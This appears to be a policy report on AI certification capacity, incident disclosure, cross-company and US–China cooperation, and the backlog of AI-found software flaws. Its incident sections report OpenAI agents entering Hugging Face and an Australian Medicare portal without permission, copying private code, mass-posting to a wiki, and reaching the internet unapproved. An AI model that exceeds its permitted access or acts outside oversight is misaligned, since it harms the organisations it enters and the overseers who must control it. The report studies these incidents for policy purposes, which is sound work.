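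An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make auditors report more truthfully. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say which mattered most. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because the test methods are unsettled. Still, a state could assign auditors from a list without needing more of them.

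### How long certification takes

Suppose 2,000 AI products need certificates, and 10 certifiers can each issue 40 a year. The figures are invented. The certifiers issue 400 a year, so the last product gets its certificate after five years:

2,000 / (10 × 40) = 5 years

This assumes that all 10 start on the same day. If only four are ready in the first year, seven in the second and all 10 from the third, they issue 160 certificates in the first year and 280 in the second. The remaining 1,560 take another 3.9 years, for a total of 5.9 years.

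Certificates also have to be renewed, because the AI Act limits them to four years for listed sensitive uses and five for AI in regulated products. With a four-year limit, the first products need renewal before the last ones have a certificate. Keeping 2,000 products certified requires 500 decisions a year. If a renewal takes as much work as a first certificate, the 10 bodies can make only 400, so the queue never clears and the system needs 13 bodies. If a renewal takes half as much work, 10 are enough. Reducing the work per renewal could therefore shorten the queue more than hiring another certifier would.

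### The backlog in European medical devices

A shortage of this kind occurred after the EU tightened its rules for medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, even though a notified body had certified its quality system. The scandal broke in 2010 and showed that both certifiers and manufacturers were poorly supervised.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required stronger clinical evidence and moved some products into stricter classes. It also required every notified body to apply for designation again. Teams from several countries and the Commission inspected each applicant, which then had to correct any faults the teams found. The process often took well over a year. The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. By then, only about 20 bodies had their new designation,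 compared with more than 50 working under the old rules shortly before the change.

Makers could keep selling most devices under old certificates until May 2024, so many waited to apply. In a January 2023 proposal, the European Commission reported that 22,793 old certificates were due to expire between 2022 and May 2024, more than 17,000 of them in 2024.

By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. There were 36 designated bodies by the end of the year. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, so a maker that applied at the start of 2023 had little or no time to spare. At their current pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024.

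That forecast implies about 264 certificates a month. At that pace, replacing the remaining roughly 15,800 old certificates would have taken another five years, until about May 2029. Fewer replacements were actually needed, because companies dropped some products and could combine others. But hospitals risked losing devices that worked well, especially those made in small numbers for children or rare conditions.

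In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices, including most implants, and to the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a maker had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September. The device still had to meet the old rules, and it could not change significantly or pose an unacceptable risk.

These conditions addressed a part of the backlog that more certifiers could not. At the October 2022 count, makers had filed only about one application for every three expiring certificates, though one application could replace several certificates. Many of the makers who had not applied were not ready. The number of designated bodies rose to about 50 by 2025, eight years after the regulation passed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end the five-year limit on certificates and replace renewals with periodic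 reviews, which would free some certifiers to work on new products.

### Why AI may need fewer certifiers

Makers of most high-risk AI systems will not have to wait for a certifier. The AI Act lists eight areas of sensitive use, and in seven of them, including recruitment, education and credit, makers check their own systems. Biometric systems, the eighth area, may need certification by a notified body. Self-assessment of biometric systems depends on harmonised standards, so missing standards would increase demand for certifiers and make their work harder.

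Software that helps doctors diagnose disease often needs a medical-device certificate already. Its maker will usually take the AI requirements to the same notified bodies that are working through the medical-device backlog, so past delays in certifying medical devices are direct evidence of the likely delay for this software. A body that is short of machine-learning experts could be slow to certify it even after hiring enough staff to assess pacemakers and hip implants.

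National authorities that are running late will also delay the designation of new certifiers, known as notified bodies. But a maker can use a notified body in another country, so those in a few large countries could supply most of the capacity. The number of designated bodies would then matter less than the hours their AI specialists have available.

Self-assessment avoids the wait for an outside certifier by having the maker assess its own product. The maker knows the product best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Self-assessment also leaves market surveillance authorities to find any mistakes after the product is on sale.

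### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and named the FAA, the US aviation regulator, as a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the FAA has long authorised private engineers to do much of the work of inspecting new aircraft, and since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has approved many of the company's designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the unit, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

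Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots tried to pull the nose up, but the software kept activating.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. During development, Boeing had also increased how far the plane's MCAS software could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

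A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not fully informed the FAA about changes to MCAS. With better information, the agency would probably have examined the software more closely. The review also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured employees who acted for the FAA.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue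 pressure.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves each new member of a company's certification unit, and managers may not interfere with the members' work. Makers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA cannot delegate the certification of certain new and critical features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The reforms did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that Boeing had reduced its managers' opportunities to retaliate against unit members, but that retaliation through pay and layoffs was still possible. The FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025.

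### The case for delegation

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated certification work itself. It had about 45,000 employees at the time, most of them outside aircraft certification. It would have had to recruit many of the new employees from the companies they would inspect, and they would gradually have lost touch with current designs.

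In the decade before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had already delegated most design approvals to company employees, and American airlines had very few fatal accidents. An official committee that reviewed the certification process reported in January 2020 that the system was effective, and that the FAA would not necessarily have made the 737 MAX safer by doing more of the work itself. It recommended improving delegation rather than abolishing it. The House committee's findings partly support this view, since they include cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing.

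Delegation therefore seems defensible for routine checks that someone else can repeat. It is much riskier for new systems whose dangers the regulator does not yet understand, and this problem is more common with advanced AI models than with aircraft. The FAA could also take back delegated work because it had the legal power and some engineers of its own. An AI regulator that delegates everything from the start may never acquire the staff to do the same.

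The history of MCAS also suggests a rule for outside evaluators that would require few extra staff. Engineers had assessed the software before Boeing made it more powerful. An AI developer may similarly keep training a model or give it new tools after an evaluator has tested it. A contract could require the developer to report such changes and let the evaluator decide whether to repeat the test.

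## Getting companies and governments to work together

A contract can require a developer to tell its evaluator when a model changes. Most people an AI incident could affect have no such contract. If one company's model gets into another organisation's computers, or a test in one country reveals a danger elsewhere, someone has to choose to pass the information on.

Companies and governments fail to share information for three main reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes everyone wants to share it but has no set way to do so or doesn't know whom to call. A contact list, a duty officer and an agreed form can fix that within weeks. Sometimes a party gains by keeping quiet, because the news would embarrass it or help a competitor. Getting it to share may take a deadline with a penalty, protection for those who report promptly, or useful information in return. Sometimes the law forbids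 sharing, which calls for a narrow exemption or a summary that leaves out the secret part.

A simple trial that gives both sides a named contact and a confidential way to send reports can help tell these problems apart. If reports arrive, the channel was the problem. If none do, the next step is to ask the company's lawyers which law prevents it from sending them. If they can name the provision, the barrier is probably real, but a general worry about "legal risk" may only be an excuse to stay silent.

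### How long two warnings took in 2026

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, entered outside systems without permission.

The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, between 11 and 13 July. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had informed law enforcement. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it linked the activity to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

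The agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and data on its platform.

The other incident involved a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. An agent gained access on 18 June (19 June in Australia). It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI learned of the access in August and emailed the government on 10 September.

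| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Late September, by the prime minister |
| Days from first access to OpenAI's notice | 9 | 83 |
| Days from OpenAI's discovery to its notice | 0 | At least 29 |

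Most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the Medicare access. It found out only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

If a law at the time had required notice within three days of discovery, the government would have heard around 15 August, 26 days sooner. If OpenAI had noticed the access immediately but still taken 29 days to report it, the government would have heard on 18 July, 54 days sooner. A reporting deadline would therefore have cut the delay by about a third, and better monitoring of the agents could have cut it by almost two thirds.

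The warning also moved slowly inside the Australian government. OpenAI had sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They started checking the report on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email.

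A better channel could have shortened this part of the delay. If OpenAI had had a direct number for the agency's security team, its message would not have sat unread for a day and a half. A list of other bodies to inform could also have brought in the AI institute sooner. Staff would still have needed time to check the warning, because a public inbox also receives false ones.

OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face came sooner, but its internal warnings had failed too. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of what was happening. A duty to report what a company "knows" depends on someone inside the company connecting such observations.

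Hugging Face also needed help that nobody had arranged in advance. Its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open model that it could run itself. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Developers could arrange such access for hospitals, power companies and other likely targets before an attack.

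### When keeping quiet pays

Another OpenAI incident that became public in September is harder to blame on a missing channel, because the company could have announced it on its own website at any time. OpenAI's agents had written to a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI did not acknowledge that it had left the incident undisclosed until the researchers published their findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, which cites Reuters.

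Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

A company can weigh the cost of reporting an incident against the risk that outsiders discover it. Suppose a report costs $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of becoming public. Reporting is cheaper only if discovery would cost the company more than $50 million (0.2 × $50 million = $10 million). If outside evaluators raise the chance of discovery to 50%, that threshold falls to $20 million.

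Governments can also reduce the legal risk of reporting incidents. Since the 1970s, American pilots who unintentionally break a rule have usually been able to avoid a penalty by reporting it within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA. AI developers have less protection. After OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. Those are normal steps after a break-in, but another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to say little.

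In September OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for cases where its models behave in unintended ways. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no fixed deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported, so even a case that serious would have no fixed publication deadline.

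Victims can receive a first warning before an investigation ends, even in complex cases that take longer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He apologised, supported compulsory reporting and said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and recipients could start to ignore them if too many are false alarms.

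Governments can also gain by holding information back. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare incident without mutual agreement. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, which weakens one reason for secrecy, that attackers could still exploit a flaw.

Mandatory reporting helps only if the law covers the incident. Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have reporting laws. California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". That term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare incident.

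The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki posts do not clearly fit either category. European rules may also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A broader rule could require a report whenever a developer's model enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the harm. It would cover both break-ins, though perhaps not posts on a wiki that anyone can edit.

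### When the law forbids sharing

Competition law bans agreements between rivals that raise prices or restrict supply. A warning that someone has found a way around a safeguard normally does neither. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. An agreement to delay new models carries more legal risk because it limits what customers can buy.

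Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan under antitrust law, though a reply may take months. Congress can also grant an exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did so for sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily. The law was written for information about attacks and vulnerabilities, so it may not cover a warning that a model deceives its testers.

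Trade-secret law usually restricts the recipient more than the owner. A developer can show its secrets to an agency without losing legal protection if the agency agrees to keep them confidential. But a federal official who passes them on without permission may be committing a crime, so the information can end up staying at one agency. The developer can avoid this by naming in advance every agency that is allowed to see it.

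Companies may also worry that journalists or competitors will obtain their reports through freedom-of-information requests. A US appeals court reduced that risk in 1992, in a case about nuclear safety reports. It ruled that an agency could withhold information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally make public.

Classification can stop officials from warning companies. If a developer's engineers lack security clearances, an intelligence agency may be unable to tell them why it considers their model dangerous. The government can clear a few people at each company, or write an unclassified summary that describes the danger but not how officials learned of it. A summary loses detail, but officials can write one much faster than they can clear an engineer.

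### Cooperation between testers and developers

To judge how well a government cooperates, it is more useful to ask what information the parties shared, how quickly they shared it and whether anyone acted on it than to count the agreements it signs.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. It said developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which they would probably not give to an organisation they did not trust. The evaluations have sometimes led to quick fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

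It is harder to see what CAISI has changed since then. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI but list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the developers did not mention.

CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, in which experts from several agencies can take part in evaluations and comment on them. CISA was represented when the taskforce began in 2024 but still did not get early access to Mythos. Rivalry between agencies may be part of the reason. Much of the taskforce's work is not public, so its influence on other decisions is hard to judge.

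The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to share research and test models together. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so the developers could have used the findings beforehand. The institutes published their joint evaluations four weeks after Sonnet's release that autumn and about two weeks after o1's release in December.

They continued to cooperate in 2025 by testing ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the agent's biological safeguards. But the 2024 agreement gave neither government a right to the other country's models, so it did not stop the White House from making its September request.

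### Cooperation among companies and institutes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. These exchanges are confidential, which probably makes companies more willing to take part but prevents outsiders from checking how quickly warnings reach other members or whether anyone acts on them.

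The Hugging Face attack provides some indirect evidence. Three days after OpenAI said that its models were responsible, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details. Some of these executives may have worked for companies outside the forum, but their demands suggest that not everyone had their questions answered through the private channel. OpenAI published its full technical report five weeks after its first statement. Hugging Face was not one of the forum's six members in 2025, so a warning that stayed inside such a group would not have reached it.

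The forum could publish yearly figures without revealing anyone's secrets. Useful ones would include how many warnings members sent, the median time from discovery to warning, and how many warnings led to a repair.

Governments have a similar group, an international network of AI institutes that nine countries and the European Commission launched in November 2024. Members first tested Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta, and later ran joint tests in several languages and on AI agents. They found that small differences in method could change the results, and this finding helps institutes design comparable tests. But these were research exercises on available models, and some took months to report, so they are weak evidence that the network could handle an urgent warning.

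Australia belongs to the network, but its own institute heard about the Medicare incident late. The institutes can warn each other only about incidents that companies and other agencies have reported to them.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

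Both governments would benefit from such a channel if an American company's agents accidentally entered Chinese infrastructure. Beijing would need to know whether the United States was attacking it, and Washington would want to reassure it quickly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that it was unclear how either government could give that assurance. Shortly before the leaders met again on 18 and 19 November, outside observers were still asking what counted as an incident and who would answer.

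Lee and Hedlin identified a more basic problem, that neither government reliably receives the information it would need to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to tell regulators about incidents, and the White House accord does not require it either. The Chinese government has broad power over its technology companies but divides AI oversight among several bodies and has no central testing unit like CAISSI. In the Medicare case, even an instant connection between two governments would have saved no time until OpenAI told one of them about the incident.

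US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November talks produced an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An oral understanding is better than none, but officials may later disagree about what it covers. There is no public record that the incident channel has been used.

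*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) called for the United States and China to talk regularly before an emergency. Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 sent each other test messages every hour. American and Chinese officials could do the same, and could rehearse an invented incident without revealing any secrets.

### Whether cooperation needs a crisis

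Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that lasting cooperation on AI may come only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse for politicians than coordination. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to accept international limits on them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights. International bodies lack the power to enforce rules, and companies know far more about their models than governments do.

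Two historical examples give this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, countries strengthened the rules on reporting dangerous disease outbreaks.

The case against waiting is that an AI crisis might leave too little time to learn. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that companies and governments should prepare their responses in advance, because otherwise they will first discuss them during the emergency. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record how they would respond to particular scenarios. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a developer and a cloud company each expecting the other to shut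 down a model that had escaped control.

The registry would not require everyone to agree on how likely each scenario is, but it would ask companies to give up some flexibility. Mengesha acknowledges that vague commitments preserve companies' bargaining power. The proposal therefore includes incentives, such as access to public computing power for companies with good plans, and financial bonds that companies lose if they fail to act.

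Uncertainty about when disaster will strike makes early cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which cooperation collapsed when participants did not know how much they had to contribute to prevent a shared loss.

An invented example shows why. Ten companies can each spend $10 million on safety, and a disaster would cost each of them $15 million. If they know that $100 million in total will prevent it and the other nine have paid, the last company should pay too, because its $10 million avoids a $15 million loss. If the amount needed is instead equally likely to be anything from $50 million to $150 million, the last company's payment reduces the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, which is worth $1.5 million to that company. It will keep its $10 million, even though the payment would be worth $15 million to the ten companies together.

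The Year 2000 computer problem had a known deadline. In 1998 Congress gave companies temporary protection from some antitrust claims so that they could share information about repairs, and governments coordinated their preparations. Nobody knows when an AI crisis might happen, but governments can set deadlines for smaller steps, such as naming a contact or holding a joint exercise.

Smaller incidents can also bring change. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents caused limited damage, yet OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy, and Australia created a taskforce and came under more pressure to pass an AI safety law in 2027. Chatham House may still be right about binding international agreements, which require much more trust. Incident reporting requires less of each party, so improving it before a major crisis seems possible.

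### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry began to cooperate more closely after an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send customers new instructions, but Three Mile Island never received them.

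By the end of 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each site about every two years. They watch people work for around two weeks, suggest improvements and grade the plant. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and sends the lessons to all its members. The grades are confidential, but company heads learn them at a yearly meeting, which puts pressure on those whose plants do badly.

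Insurance adds a financial incentive. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Their contributions are now capped at more than $150 million per reactor for each accident, so every operator has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

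INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then told the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who described the case in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to act.

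Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so their effects are hard to separate. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO's peer inspectors and the NRC had missed.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
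|---|---|---|
| An accident at one company hurts the others | Strongly | Partly |
| Companies can share lessons without helping a rival | Mostly, in 1979 | Often not |
| Other companies' engineers can judge the work | Yes | Yes, but they might see trade secrets |
| Companies share insurance costs | Yes | No |
| A regulator can stop unsafe operation | Yes | In the EU, but only by improvised means in the United States |

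Competition is probably the biggest difference between electricity companies in 1979 and AI developers. Most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they did not compete for customers. An AI developer might gain customers when a rival has an accident, even if it also brings stricter rules for everyone. Inspectors from rival companies could also learn how a competitor builds its models. Independent evaluators such as METR could do the inspections instead, though they are short of staff.

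A law could create the insurance link by requiring large developers to contribute to a common fund that pays for damage caused by any of them. Setting fair contributions would be difficult because there are few past claims to base them on. The EU could connect such a scheme to the AI Office's existing powers, but the US Congress would first have to give an agency similar powers.

INPO's system for sharing near misses would be easier to copy because it does not depend on joint insurance or inspections by competitors. The Frontier Model Forum could extend its existing agreement to companies such as Hugging Face and set a deadline for a first warning.

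## Foreseeing where the delay moves after a fix

Speeding up one step of a process usually sends more work to the next. When developers send warnings sooner, for example, the people who receive them have more to check and repair. If those people were already busy, the delay moves to them. An analyst can often predict this before anyone pays for the fix.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Engineers now write this as:

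overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If 60% of a process becomes ten times faster, the result is:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

If a fix cuts one part of a 100-day process from 60 days to six and the other 40 days stay the same, the whole process takes 46 days. Even if the improved part took no time, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast as it was originally. The unchanged steps now take 87% of the time. Halving them would save 20 days, while making the improved part ten times faster again would save about five.

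Software development shows a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If Amdahl's law fully explained the gap, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough because developers may also have put more code into each release or written code that nobody needed.

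Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but extra work can slow them because waits grow sharply when a team nears its capacity, as in the earlier testing queue.

### Software flaws found, checked and patched

The clearest recent example is the repair of open-source software. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, check reports of security flaws and write the patches. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had caught the US government unprepared. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer on how fast anyone could find them.

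The June figures below come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The last two rows are calculated.

| | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
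| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled.

These counts are imprecise. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the patch count is probably too low. Some reports are false alarms or duplicates, although Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November update, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's count is higher, perhaps because it includes repairs that the ledger does not yet show.

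Checking was slow even before reports reached the maintainers. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each possible flaw and write a report if it is real. On 8 October it reported more than 29,000 possible flaws and said it had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376, while the number of possible flaws had grown by roughly 9,000. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take more than five years.

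### How checking moved to the maintainers

Anthropic reduced the security firms' workload partly by sending reports straight to maintainers. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out without the firms checking them. Some maintainers had asked for this. In October Anthropic also released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. But other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed time to write patches.

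Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Poireault reported that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Yet the security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. The firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer would never fix it or someone else has already reported it. Curl is also among the most heavily checked programs, so it may have fewer serious flaws left.

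Stenberg said in an October talk (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick. Suppose assessment takes nine hours and the repair takes one. An AI tool that wrote the patch instantly would make the whole job only 1.1 times faster, while a tool that halved the assessment time would make it 1.8 times faster.

Other projects have had similar trouble. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Some organisations have reduced the number of reports they accept. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity,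 AI is kind of a problem* reported that curl stopped paying for reports early in 2026 and that Google suspended submissions to its open-source reward programme from 1 October. These measures protect the people who sort reports but also discourage researchers who have found real flaws.

More money may not help if it buys the wrong thing. Many open-source projects lack reliable funding for maintenance (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The fund gives out credits for using Claude, which can help write patches but cannot pay a volunteer to take a day off work. Anthropic also announced a scanning service alongside the fund, but a person must still approve every patch it proposes (The Next Web, 2026).

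It seems more useful for whoever finds the flaws to do more of the sorting. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, first had projects describe which attacks mattered to them. Scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less and produced fewer irrelevant findings, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

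A surge in newly found flaws does not always create a backlog. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

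If maintainers caught up, the delay would move to the users, who have to install the patches. The security company Tuskira estimated that it takes three to five months from a private report to an installed fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Businesses commonly spend two to six weeks of that time testing a patch, because it can break working software.

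### The US vulnerability database

Users also need to know which patches to install first. In its National Vulnerability Database, NIST adds a severity score and the names of the affected products to each publicly listed flaw, a step it calls enrichment.

The backlog in NIST's National Vulnerability Database began in February 2024, when the analysts' contract lapsed and their work almost stopped, and it had little to do with AI. Managers had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not bid again, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). A new contract began in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November. NIST had promised to clear the backlog, then about 13,000 flaws, by the end of September, but it had grown to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

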